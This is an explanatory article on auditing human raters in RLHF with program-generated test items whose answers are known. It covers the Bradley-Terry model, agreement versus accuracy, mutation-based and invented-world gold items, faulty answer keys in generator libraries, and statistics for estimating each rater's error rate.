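# Auditing human feedback with generated test items whose answers are known

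## How human feedback is collected, and why its errors are hard to see

In AI training, human feedback consists of people's judgments about a model's outputs. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect tens of thousands of these choices and use them to train chatbots to give the kind of answer people preferred. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most of the people who make the choices are paid contractors, known as raters.

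Raters make mistakes, and a model trained on their judgments will pick up some of those mistakes. A developer would therefore like to know how often each rater is wrong. Most of the work has no answer key to check raters against, since a developer who had one would hardly need the raters. The developer can instead slip in test items made by a program that also computes the correct answers, and score each rater on those. How well this can work depends on what kind of judgments raters give and what happens to them afterwards.

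### One comparison, from rater to model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the Suez Canal opened and where to read more about it. The developer has the model produce two answers to this request (the prompt). Answer A gives the year, 1869, in a single line and suggests an encyclopaedia. Answer B runs to three paragraphs, gives 1859, the year digging began, and ends with a link to a page that does not exist. A rater reads both and clicks on one. The system stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

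A well-documented early example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with the help of about 40 contractors (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). To save time, the contractors ranked four to nine answers at once. A ranking of nine answers orders every pair among them, so one prompt could yield 36 comparisons. OpenAI used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single number for a prompt and an answer instead of text. Training adjusts this model until the answers the contractors chose tend to get higher numbers than the answers they rejected.

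The last step needs no raters. The chatbot answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) changes the chatbot to raise its scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. InstructGPT went through this step on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Mistakes in rating answers about the Suez Canal therefore affect answers on other topics too. If raters regularly pick the long answer with the dead link, the reward model will give high scores to length and links in general, and training will push the chatbot towards both.

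### The Bradley-Terry formula

The rule that turns choices into scores dates from 1952 and bears the names of two statisticians, Bradley and Terry. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to contractors who compared clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of two answers. Then

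P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

which is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Say the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, e^−1.5 is about 0.22, and the probability comes to 1/1.22, or 0.82: the prediction is that 82 raters in 100 would pick A. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, since, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, only differences in scores matter.

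Fitting a reward model uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from raters' choices. For each stored comparison, the training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice, and adjusts the scores to lower the average penalty. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.20 if the rater picks A and 1.70 if the rater picks B. A choice that contradicts the current scores therefore moves them much more than one that confirms them. This larger shift is appropriate when the rater has noticed something the scores do not yet reflect, but it is unwanted when the rater was not paying attention, and the formula has no term that distinguishes the two cases.

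Christiano and colleagues saw part of this problem from the start. Under the plain formula, the chance that a rater picks the worse clip approaches zero as the gap in scores widens, but real people sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs. The researchers therefore assumed that every rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps any predicted preference at 95%.

### Who does the rating

The work has changed since contractors spent three to five seconds on a video clip. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes hundreds of contractors who read real conversations with ChatGPT, summarise what they think the user wanted, and then rate and criticise a set of replies. Other projects for OpenAI can involve more than ten thousand people, according to an internal document obtained by Cox (2026) for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Mercor, which recruits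 professionals for this kind of work, says about 30,000 are active on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site. The feature describes professionals who write detailed criteria for a good answer as well as scoring answers.

The best-paid workers earn high rates, as PYMNTS reports in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a more mixed workforce, which includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who rate in the evenings, and recent holders of advanced degrees who cannot find other work. Complaints from American data workers in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* include time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics, all of which are likely to affect the labels.

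AI models now do part of the judging. Human comparisons are expensive (a contract of about half a million dollars counts as small), and Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF use feedback from an AI model instead. The balance between human and AI judgments behind the latest models is not public. When a program can check an answer, such as a sum or a piece of code, a developer can often do without a human or AI judge, so raters are increasingly left with material that no program can check.

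*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' ability to decide for themselves, compared an AI judge with crowdworkers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, the ratings of o3, an OpenAI model, agreed with the average rating of a group of crowdworkers at 0.583. A single crowdworker agreed with the average of the others at only 0.320. This is good evidence that o3 predicts the crowd better than one member does, but weaker evidence that o3 is right, because the crowd may be wrong. The researchers say that crowdworkers are not a source of ground truth. When they reviewed cases where o3 and the crowd disagreed, they tended to side with o3, which is some further evidence that it is right. But AI judges also need to be checked, often against human ratings.

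### Agreement is not accuracy

Developers have mostly judged their raters by agreement, which is how often raters give the same label. If three raters see the Suez Canal pair and all pick answer B, because it is fuller and seems to have a source, agreement is 100% and accuracy is zero. If two of the three pick the better answer on another pair, accuracy is 67%, but agreement is 33%, because only one of the three possible pairings of raters agrees. A developer who kept only the items with high agreement would keep the Suez Canal pair and discard the one that was labeled more accurately.

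Errors like the one in this example also occur in practice. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that crowdworkers giving feedback for an early Anthropic model often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work, "probably one of the simplest possible 'lies' to debunk". When most raters err in the same direction, they share a bias that averaging labels from more raters does not remove. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters who must pick text that satisfies certain constraints may all come to favour evasive answers with little content. Lambert also lists biases towards long answers, certain kinds of formatting and flattery.

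A published agreement rate does not establish how accurate the raters were. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair has a right answer, all raters are equally accurate, and they err independently, then two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)², where p is each rater's accuracy. Setting this equal to 0.726 gives an accuracy of about 84% or 16%, because the expression is unchanged when right and wrong are swapped. An accuracy of 16% is implausible for raters in general, but conceivable on pairs where a showy wrong answer competes with a dull right one. Without the assumption of independence, average accuracy could be anywhere between 14% and 86%.

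OpenAI used a screening test to choose its main group of raters. In the same data, a second group from the same vendors, chosen without the test, agreed with one another more often than the main group did, at 77.3%. This may have an innocent explanation, but if agreement tracked skill, one would expect the screened group to agree more often.

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead of raw agreement. Kappa is the amount by which two raters' agreement exceeds chance, divided by the largest amount by which it could. If raters choose between two equally popular options, chance alone yields 50% agreement, so an agreement of 72.6% becomes a kappa of (0.726 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.45. Kappa corrects only for chance, so two raters who make all the same mistakes over a mixed batch of items still have a kappa of 1.

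### What the labels leave open

Disagreement among raters is also hard to interpret. Suppose six of ten raters prefer response A to response B. A may be better, and four raters misread it. A may be short and B thorough, and six of the raters prefer short answers. Or two raters may have studied the pair and chosen A, while the other eight clicked at random and split four to four. The stored data are identical in all three cases, so the reward model learns the same thing from each, that A deserves a slightly higher score. But the developer should correct the four labels in the first case, leave the disagreement alone in the second, and discard the eight random labels in the third.

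Raters misread outputs, honestly disagree, and click at random. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries still missed over half of the critical errors. Honest disagreement is at least as well documented. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces disagreement among mental-health experts to different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot reconcile, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that pooling judgments can hide acceptable interpretations. One anonymous contractor told Cox of either choosing without looking or picking the worst output on purpose, but a single account doesn't show how common this is. Some raters also hand the work to a chatbot, and some have no settled preference to report, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026).

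A long record for each rater helps a little. It can reveal someone who clicks at random between two options, because they will agree with colleagues about half the time on both easy and hard pairs. But a careful rater with unusual tastes may agree with colleagues just as rarely, and a rater who makes all the same mistakes as their colleagues will look excellent.

### What an audit should deliver

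A useful audit would produce an error rate for each rater, which is the probability that the rater's label differs from the correct one on a stated kind of item. The kind of item must be stated because a rater who is wrong on 12% of comparisons between two sums may do far better or worse on medical advice. The audit would also produce a list of raters to remove. The clearest candidates are spammers, whose labels carry no information about the correct answer. Raters who try and often fail are a different problem.

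The developer would also want a way to correct the reward model for rater error. Ordinary fitting treats every label as correct. Christiano and colleagues had to assume a single error rate for all raters, but an audit could supply measured rates. Finally, the audit should include a plain statement of what remains unknown. Much of raters' work is judging open-ended answers for which no procedure yields an agreed correct verdict, and a rater's error rate on sums does not by itself show how well they judge the tone of a condolence letter.

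Published practice has fallen well short of this. Bai and colleagues selected crowdworkers by spot-checking their writing rather than their labels, guessing that good writers would be good judges. When they later compared the workers' labels with those of Anthropic's own researchers, the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, and the comparison could not show which group was right when they disagreed. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, notes that outsiders cannot check whether a commercial model reflects the instructions its raters received, because the companies keep the process closed. Even a developer with full access needs gold items, whose correct answers it already knows, mixed in with the target items, whose labels it wants but does not know, and raters must not be able to tell the two apart.

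## Test items made by a program that knows the answer

The usual way to get a gold item is to ask someone more trusted than the rater. Khan describes a small example in *How Do You Grade the Graders?*. A team hired three people to transcribe, translate and summarise calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. Doctors, administrators or the team's most senior annotator have already worked through three of the 30 recordings in each batch. The system scores the new annotator's versions of those three against theirs, and the annotator does not know which three they are. The team also saves a copy of the trusted answer when a recording enters a batch, so that earlier scores don't change if a doctor later fixes a typo.

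Each of these gold items takes a trusted person's time, and its answer key is only as good as that person's judgment. A generated item is a gold item made by a program that also computes its answer. Once the developer has written the program, it can produce as many items as needed. The answers no longer depend on anyone's opinion of a particular item, but they do depend on the program being correct, which is a less safe assumption than it sounds.

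Several other checks resemble generated test items. An attention check, such as a line in the middle of a form that tells the rater to select option 3, also has a known answer, but it only catches people who aren't reading and doesn't measure how well the others judge. An entrance test is given before the work starts. Appen, a data-labelling company, uses the same test questions twice, first in a quiz that people must pass before they start a job and then hidden in the work itself. Generated items can be used in both ways, though passing on the first day is weak evidence of how well someone will judge in the fourth week. To test a statistical method rather than a person, researchers use simulated raters, which are programs that produce labels with a chosen error rate, and check whether the method recovers that rate.

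### Building a small world

A test writer can be sure of an answer by making up the facts it depends on. *CLEVR* (2016), an early example, tests image understanding. It pairs each question with a small program built from operations such as counting and comparing, and running that program on a description of the scene gives the answer.

*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) does the same with invented people. Its software generates family trees, adds friendships at random, and gives everyone a job, a hobby and a date of birth that fits the family. Templates turn these facts into a short encyclopaedia-style article about each person. A grammar then assembles questions, from "Who is the friend of David?" to questions about the nephew of the friend of whoever has birdwatching as a hobby. For each question, the software also writes a matching query in Prolog, a programming language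 for logic, which returns everyone who fits. Generating a world of 1,000 people takes about three seconds. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) extends the generator to train AI agents.

These systems were built for AI models, which have to produce an answer. A rater usually compares two answers, so an audit needs a wrong answer as well as the right one. For example, a program might invent four stations, a train timetable and a rule that travellers need at least ten minutes to change trains.

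| From | Leaves | To | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 08:05 | Corve | 08:40 |
| Ashby | 08:35 | Corve | 09:10 |
| Corve | 08:50 | Dunmore | 09:25 |
| Corve | 09:20 | Dunmore | 09:55 |
| Dunmore | 09:35 | Elstow | 10:10 |
| Dunmore | 10:05 | Elstow | 10:40 |

The question is which trains will get someone from Ashby to Elstow by 11:00. The program lists every combination of trains that works and picks two that have no train in common. It writes up the first as "Leave Ashby at 08:05 and change at Corve for the 08:50 to Dunmore. The 09:35 from there reaches Elstow at 10:10." It words the second differently and changes one departure time: "Take the 08:35 from Ashby. At Corve you change to the 09:25, and at Dunmore to the 10:05, which gets you to Elstow at 10:40."

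Both answers read well, but the second gives the wrong departure time. The train leaves Corve at 09:20, not 09:25, and it is the last one of the morning, so a traveller who relies on the second answer may be stranded. The program stores the first answer as the correct choice.

The program has to check that the false time does not match another train from the same station. It also has to vary which answer comes first, which wording contains the error, and whether the error is in the earlier or the later trip. The two answers should recommend different trains, because if they described the same trip, a rater could find the one number that differs and check a single row of the timetable, however long the trip was.

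### Setting the difficulty

The number of changes controls how hard the timetable item is. Each answer gives one departure time for a direct trip and another for every change. With c changes, the two answers contain 2(c + 1) departure times in total, one of which is false. A rater who looks them up in random order will check an average of 1.5 departure times to find the false one on a direct trip, and 3.5 on a trip with two changes.

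The setting also separates careful raters from hasty ones. Suppose a hasty rater checks only the first departure in each answer and guesses if both are right. If the error is equally likely to fall on any train in a trip with c changes, this rater catches it with probability 1/(c + 1) and otherwise has an even chance of choosing correctly, which gives an accuracy of (c + 2)/(2(c + 1)). That is 100% on direct trips, 75% with one change and 67% with two. A careful rater would stay near 100% throughout, so a developer could not tell the two apart using only direct trips.

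Some evidence suggests that changes of train are hard for people in particular. Gallotti, Porter and Barthelemy (2015), in *Information measures and cognitive limits in multilayer navigation*, start from the finding that people can keep track of about four objects in visual working memory. A trip with two changes has four places to remember (the origin, the destination and two stations in between), so one would expect trouble to begin at the third change. They also count the possible wrong turnings. If the first line meets eight others, and the second meets eight besides the one the traveller came from, a trip with two changes is one of 64 possibilities, or 6 bits of information. They put the limit of what people can handle unaided at about 8 bits. This suggests a second setting for the timetable, the number of irrelevant trains. Their work concerns transit maps, though, and a rater who can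 scroll back through a table may cope with more, so a developer would still need to test the settings on people.

Difficulty has to come from the structure of the problem. *AutoGym* (2026), which generates practice tasks for AI agents, warns that the difficulty of tasks written in a single pass is often "largely cosmetic", because the wording is convoluted but the task is no harder to solve. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) follow the useful rule that an easier problem should always be part of a harder one. For example, anyone who can sort eleven numbers can sort ten. The rule also holds for the timetable, since checking a trip with three changes includes checking one with two.

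### Altering a correct item

The false 09:25 came from altering a correct answer. The same method works on real material, as long as someone has confirmed that the original is right. In *Programmatic Gold*, Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues (2011) used it to audit crowdsourced work at CrowdFlower, whose platform Appen now owns.

Staff first audit a sample of finished work by hand and note what kinds of mistakes raters make. For each kind, they define a mutation, a rule for introducing that error into a correct record. A program then applies the mutations to records that staff have confirmed are correct, and each altered record becomes a gold item. Because the mutation is known, the program can also show raters who miss the error exactly what it was.

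One of their examples concerns Gramercy Tavern, a restaurant in New York. Suppose raters check the web addresses in business listings, and the audit found that they often accept another restaurant's address. A program can take the restaurant's confirmed listing, replace its web address with another restaurant's, and send it out among the ordinary listings. A rater who approves the altered listing has made the mistake the mutation was designed to catch.

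Oleson and colleagues sampled evenly over the types of error instead of copying the proportions they found in real work. In a hypothetical audit where 2% of errors involve businesses that have closed, a set of 20 gold items in natural proportions will contain no closed business about two times in three, and the developer will learn nothing about how raters handle them. Sampling evenly fixes this, but the overall score no longer estimates how often the rater is wrong on real listings, where one or two kinds of error may dominate. The developer therefore has to keep a separate error rate for each kind and weight them afterwards.

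Once staff have defined the mutations, a program can turn each confirmed record into several gold items. Oleson and colleagues tried the method in two experiments and concluded that it reduced the manual work of managing raters and improved the results. They were evaluating their own company's method. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, interpret the work as evidence that a developer can raise the share of gold items without raising costs.

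A large stock of gold items is useful because raters can learn to recognise the items in a small one. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that a small pool causes problems when gold items are repeated and workers flag them. A rater who recognises the gold items can answer them correctly and rush through everything else, so the rater's score stays high while the rest of the work gets worse.

Small gold sets run out quickly. The hotline team lets each person do at most two batches a day, which means up to six gold recordings. At that pace, a fixed stock of 60 would last ten working days before every gold item was a repeat. A stock of 20,000 would last one person more than a decade, although it would run out sooner if people told each other about the items. A generator that builds worlds never has to repeat an item. In PhantomWiki, the number of possible friendship networks alone grows exponentially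 with the square of the number of people.

Fresh items stop raters from relying on memory of particular questions and answers, but they work less well against a rater who has noticed what test items tend to look like. Altered records are harder to recognize as tests because everything in them except the error is real. However, the mutations cover only errors that auditors have noticed. If auditors and raters overlook the same kind of mistake, the audit will miss this shared bias. The approach extends to degraded translations and code with inserted bugs, though it is harder to be sure that these altered versions are worse.

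### Existing generators, and how often their keys are wrong

A developer who prefers invented worlds can start with *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of more than 100 task generators covering arithmetic, logic, geometry, games and more. One of the simplest tasks is to count the legs on one crab, two lobsters, one human, one cow and one bee, which have 42 in total. Raising the maximum number of animals makes the sum longer. The library has separate settings for difficulty, for the basic structure of a problem and for style, such as the names of variables, so a developer can change how an item looks without changing how hard it is.

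Other collections have followed. Zeng and colleagues built 400 generators, and *TRON* (2026) offers 520 that produce images. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) adapts 94 of the Reasoning Gym tasks to 14 languages, which would help with raters who do not work in English. These collections were all built to train and test AI models. They supply questions and a way to check answers, but an auditor would have to add plausible wrong answers.

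Some of these generators can make items that would be very hard to solve from scratch. Zeng and colleagues create a Sudoku by filling in a complete grid and then hiding some of the cells. For a calculus problem, they pick a function, differentiate it, and ask for the integral of the result. In both cases the program starts with the answer, so it never needs to solve the problem.

The answer keys in such libraries are not always reliable. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, audited two popular collections and confirmed serious defects in 13 of the 105 Reasoning Gym tasks and in nine SynLogic generators. In one SynLogic puzzle, the solver has to fill a grid so that the "greater than" and "less than" signs between cells hold true. The generator made the grid first and then chose the signs at random, regardless of the numbers. With four signs, the chance that all of them fit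 the stored solution is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. One scorer in Reasoning Gym gave full marks to any answer that was not blank.

Two of the faulty tasks are similar to the train timetable. A calendar task could show an end date in the wrong year when the period ran past New Year. A task about time intervals sometimes deleted the time of day before computing the answer, so the key was based on different information than the question showed. Dobler and colleagues describe a subtler case, a database query that starts on 05/12/2013 and ends on 06/12/2013. The key is 31 days, which is correct for an American reader, but a European reader would answer one day and be marked wrong.

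Sileo and colleagues caution that their audits do not rank the libraries, since they corrected their own collection repeatedly and reviewed the other two only afterwards. But the number of defects they found shows that an auditor cannot take the answer keys on trust. A faulty generator can repeat the same mistake in thousands of items, so its errors do not average out, and raters who worked out the right answer are marked wrong. These errors also distort the estimated error rate.

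Their review procedure would suit an audit of raters well. They gave the easiest items to a small AI model, reasoning that errors on easy items are simple to identify. Whenever the model's answer did not earn full marks, a stronger model examined the case, and then a person did. They never treated a model's verdict as the truth. Before showing raters any generated items, a developer could give the easiest ones to a few careful people and investigate every item on which those people disagree with the key.

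### Balance and resemblance

Test items need correct keys and a range of difficulty, and a rater must not be able to score well on them without reading. Appen advises its customers to spread the correct answers evenly, so that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" about half the time. If every item in a set of gold items made by mutation contains an error, a rater who rejects everything gets a perfect score, so the set must also include confirmed records that the program has not changed.

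Less obvious clues can cause the same problem. Sileo and colleagues recommend testing whether crude rules, based on the length of a text or the words in it, predict the answer better than chance. For the timetable, a developer could generate 1,000 items and test rules such as "always pick the first answer", "always pick the shorter one" and "always pick the trip that leaves later". Each should be right about half the time. If the shorter answer is right in 70% of items, raters who like short answers will score well, and a developer might mistake that preference for skill.

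The hardest requirement to meet is that test items resemble the target items. A program can compute the answer only when it fully controls the facts, and text written under that much control tends to be stiff. A typical PhantomWiki article contains sentences like "The job of David is a farmer." Gong and colleagues tried having a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, write the articles more naturally, but they kept the templates because the model's articles contained factual errors. Newer models would make fewer such errors, but even one invented fact can make the answer key wrong, so a person or program would have to check each article.

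For the timetable, a partial solution would be to have a language model reword both answers and a program then check that every station and time is still in place. This works because the facts that matter are few and easy to find in the text. But the check would not catch an added remark about a station café that does not exist, and a careful rater might rightly mark down the correct answer for that.

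Altered records resemble real work more closely because they start as real work, but a person has to confirm that the originals are correct, and the inserted error has to be clearly an error. A program can establish that a web address is wrong, but not that a slightly colder tone in a letter is a mistake. It therefore gets harder to combine close resemblance with a known answer as the target items become more open-ended. Timetables and listings are easy to make into sound gold items, but they resemble only part of what raters do.

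### Hidden and visible gold

In the hotline project, raters never learn which recordings were gold items. With the alternative, visible gold, a rater completes an item as usual and only then learns that it was a test, how they did, and what the right answer was. Appen's platform works this way when a rater gets a test question wrong, and the company asks its customers to write an explanation for each answer.

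Hettiachchi and colleagues measured how visible gold affects the quality of work. They had people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, draw a box around every face in 140 photographs, each containing one to 14 faces. They scored each box by its overlap with the correct box, as a percentage of the total area the two boxes covered, so a perfect match scored 100 and a missed face scored 0. The average score was 73.7 without gold and 75.5 with one visible gold item for every four ordinary ones.

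That is a modest gain, but the other methods they tried first all had lower averages than the group without gold. Paying by the number of faces in the photograph gave 69.1, and promising a later bonus for correct boxes gave 59.5. The researchers then improved the visible gold. Their final version tested people often at first and less often later, retested them right after a failure, and blocked those who kept failing. It also paid bonuses and showed each person's current accuracy at the top of the screen. The average reached 79.3.

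The timing of the gold items also mattered. The group that saw them all at the start had the same overall average as the group tested regularly, 75.5, but its work got worse over time, much as work did without gold items. Quality held steady when tests continued throughout. This is a good reason not to rely on an entrance test alone.

The study does not show that visible gold works better than hidden gold, because no group had hidden gold with the same warnings and rewards. It also does not show that people learned from the feedback. Many people who saw visible gold left after a few tasks, and if the weaker ones were more likely to leave, the average would have risen without anyone improving. People may also have worked harder because they knew someone was checking.

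Which of these explanations is right may not matter to a developer who only wants better labels, but it matters for an audit, because feedback changes the person whose error rate the developer is trying to measure. A rater who has just seen several false departure times explained will look for them in the next timetable, but may not get better at checking medical advice. Visible gold also shows raters which items are tests, so they can warn one another about particular items, which soon spoils a fixed set. On the other hand, raters can object when a visible item has the wrong key. With hidden gold, the European rater who answered "one day" would get a lower score and never find out why.

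Generating items makes it practical to use both visible items for training and hidden items for measurement. The two sets should come from different generators. If both consist of invented timetables, raters will have learned from the training feedback what a test item looks like and may recognize the hidden ones.

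## Estimating how often a rater is wrong

A rater who gets 20 of 200 gold items wrong has an estimated error rate of 10%. Very different mistakes can produce the same average. Suppose half the items are correct business listings and half are listings altered to show another company's web address, and the rater responds as follows.

| | Rater approves | Rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct listing | 96 | 4 |
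| Altered listing | 16 | 84 |

A table like this is a confusion matrix. Each row holds the items with the same correct answer, and each column holds the items that got the same response. Dividing each count by its row total gives a rate. This rater wrongly rejects 4% of correct listings and wrongly approves 16% of altered ones. When a task has two options, these two error rates are enough to fill in the whole matrix, because each row adds up to 100%.

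To predict errors on target items, a developer also needs the prevalence, which is the share of items with each correct answer. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* estimates it as a third quantity alongside each rater's two rates. If only 5% of real listings have a wrong address, this rater will be wrong on 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 16%, or 4.6% of them, less than half the rate on the test. But nearly half of the listings the rater rejects will be correct, because correct listings are so much more common.

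When raters compare two answers, the rows of the matrix can stand for "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better". Someone who always clicks on the first answer has error rates of 0% and 100%, while someone who clicks at random has 50% in both rows. Both are wrong half the time overall, and only the matrix shows the difference between them, which helps a developer later decide whom to remove.

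In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) measured the errors of an AI judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, as it checked short science answers against lists of ten claims that a good answer might make. The judge was wrong about 4.72% of the claims overall, but its error rate depended heavily on whether the answer made the claim. It credited answers with 10.4% of the claims they did not make and overlooked only 0.1% of the claims they did make.

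### How much a short test can show

An estimate from a few gold items depends heavily on luck. A 95% confidence interval shows this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 tests. The textbook interval for a share p of correct answers on n items is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), but it works badly on short tests. For a rater with 18 of 20 correct, it runs from 77% to an impossible 103%. For a rater with 20 of 20 correct, it has zero width, even though 20 items are too few to prove that the rater never errs.

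The Wilson interval avoids both problems. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

A score of 18 out of 20 gives an interval of about 70% to 97% for the rater's accuracy, so the error rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. A score of 180 out of 200 gives about 85% to 93%. Ten times as many items make the interval only about three times narrower. A score of 20 out of 20 gives about 84% to 100%.

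*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends either this interval or a Bayesian one for small tests of AI models, which have the same problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods on simulated yes-or-no data and found that the Wilson interval and a similar Bayesian one, the Jeffreys interval, did best.

Splitting a score into a confusion matrix increases the uncertainty because each row has fewer items. For the rater who checked listings, the 16% rate of wrong approvals has an interval from 10% to 24%, and the 4% rate of wrong rejections has an interval from 2% to 10%.

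The formula also treats the items as independent, but generated items often are not. A rater who misunderstands the ten-minute rule for changing trains may fail many timetable items for that one reason. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tested AI models on games, repeated trials shared a prompt and a game. Intervals that accounted for this dependence were typically about four times as wide as Wilson intervals.

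### Pooling raters

Luck is especially misleading when a developer compares many raters. If 100 raters are all 90% accurate and each answers 20 gold items, on average about 12 will get a perfect score and about four will get 15 or fewer right. The developer might reward the 12 and dismiss the four, although all 100 are equally accurate.

Pooling reduces this problem by combining each rater's score with what the developer knows about the whole group. Suppose records from many raters show an average accuracy of 90%, and true accuracies vary around it with a standard deviation of just under five percentage points. This carries about as much weight as having already seen each rater get 36 out of 40 items right, so the pooled estimate adds these imaginary items to the real ones. A rater who gets 20 out of 20 has a pooled estimate of (36 + 20)/(40 + 20), or 93%, and one who gets 15 out of 20 has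 an estimate of 85%. Both estimates are two thirds of the way from the raw score to the group average. A rater who gets 300 out of 400 has the same raw score as the one with 15 out of 20, but a pooled estimate of 76%, because the 400 real items far outweigh the 40 imaginary ones.

The adjustment assumes that every rater comes from the same population, and it overestimates the accuracy of those who do not. Someone who clicks at random and gets 10 out of 20 items right receives a pooled accuracy estimate of 77%. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) describes methods that blend each rater's confusion matrix with one for the whole workforce, and others that first sort raters into groups with similar habits and pool within each group. Grouping should help with random clickers if there are enough of them to form a group.

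### How many gold items to use

Every gold item takes up time that a rater could spend on a target item. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013) works out the best balance between the two for raters who estimate numbers, such as prices. In its simplest model, an answer is the true value plus the rater's bias plus random noise. The bias is a fixed amount by which that rater tends to be too high or too low, and the noise has the same variance, σ², for every rater.

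Each rater gives l answers, of which k are on gold items. The average gap between the rater's answers and the key on those k items is an estimate of the rater's bias, with a variance of σ²/k. The developer subtracts this estimate from each of the rater's answers to target items. A corrected answer then contains its own noise, with variance σ², and the error in the bias estimate, so its total variance is σ²(1 + 1/k). Averaging r raters' corrected answers to a target item divides this by r. Since each rater has only l − k answers left for target items, r is proportional to l − k, and the expected squared error is proportional to

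(1 + 1/k) / (l − k).

More gold items shrink both the numerator and the denominator. Setting the derivative to zero gives k² + 2k = l, so the best number of gold items is k = √(l + 1) − 1, which is close to the square root of l. For l = 400 answers, the best k is 19.

| Gold items among 400 answers | Squared error above the minimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 19 | 0% |
| 40 | 3% |
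| 100 | 22% |

For 400 answers, anything from 10 to 40 gold items is nearly as good as the optimum of 19, so a developer does not need to find the exact number. The best number grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers, so the best share of gold items falls as the work gets longer, from 4 of 25 answers to 99 of 10,000. If raters also differ in how noisy they are, there is more to learn about each of them, and the best number for 400 answers rises to about 32.

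The square-root rule is only a rough guide for preference data, because the theorem covers numerical estimates and a choice between two answers has no numerical bias to subtract. The rule also minimises the error in the final labels rather than the uncertainty about any particular rater, which is what matters in an audit. If a rater gets 90% of about 20 gold items right, the interval for their accuracy runs from 70% to 97%. That may be good enough for adjusting labels, but it is a poor basis for judging a person. Narrowing the interval to about 84% to 94% takes 140 gold items. If these came out of the same 400 answers, the squared error in the labels would be 40% above the minimum. A developer can avoid this increase by using 20 gold items a week for seven weeks, as long as the rater's accuracy stays about the same.

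For preference data, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, suggest using between a few tens and a hundred gold items whose answers are certain and whose format matches the ordinary work. They also identify a limit on what longer tests can do when a bonus depends on passing, because a more precise test makes it safer for a rater to work only slightly better than the pass mark requires.

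### Learning about raters from target items

Answers to target items also help estimate the raters' biases. If Ana's price estimates are $5 above Ben's on every product that both have judged, their biases differ by about $5, whatever the products cost. A joint estimate finds the prices and biases that together best fit all the answers, on both gold and target items. Items judged by more than one rater show how the raters' biases differ, so the gold items are needed only to estimate the overall level of bias, since the difference between Ana and Ben would be the same if both gave estimates $10 lower.

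This greatly reduces the number of gold items needed. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler show that, with random assignment and as many raters as target items, the best number of gold items per rater is near l/√n, where l is the number of answers each rater gives and n is the number of target items. For 600 raters who each give 50 answers, this is two gold items per rater, compared with six when gold items are the only source of information. However, each target item in this example gets 48 answers. If a developer buys only one label for each item, no two raters label the same item, and the joint estimate is no better than using gold items alone.

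The joint estimate also depends more on the model being right. In one simulation, each rater had a bias and a personal noise level, but the fitted model assumed that nobody had a bias. The joint estimate then worked best when almost half of each rater's answers went to gold items, and even then it was much less accurate than scoring raters on gold items alone. A model that ignores bias treats a tendency most raters share as part of the true value, so it gives the best scores to raters who share that tendency. Scoring on gold items alone avoids this because it compares each rater only with the known answers.

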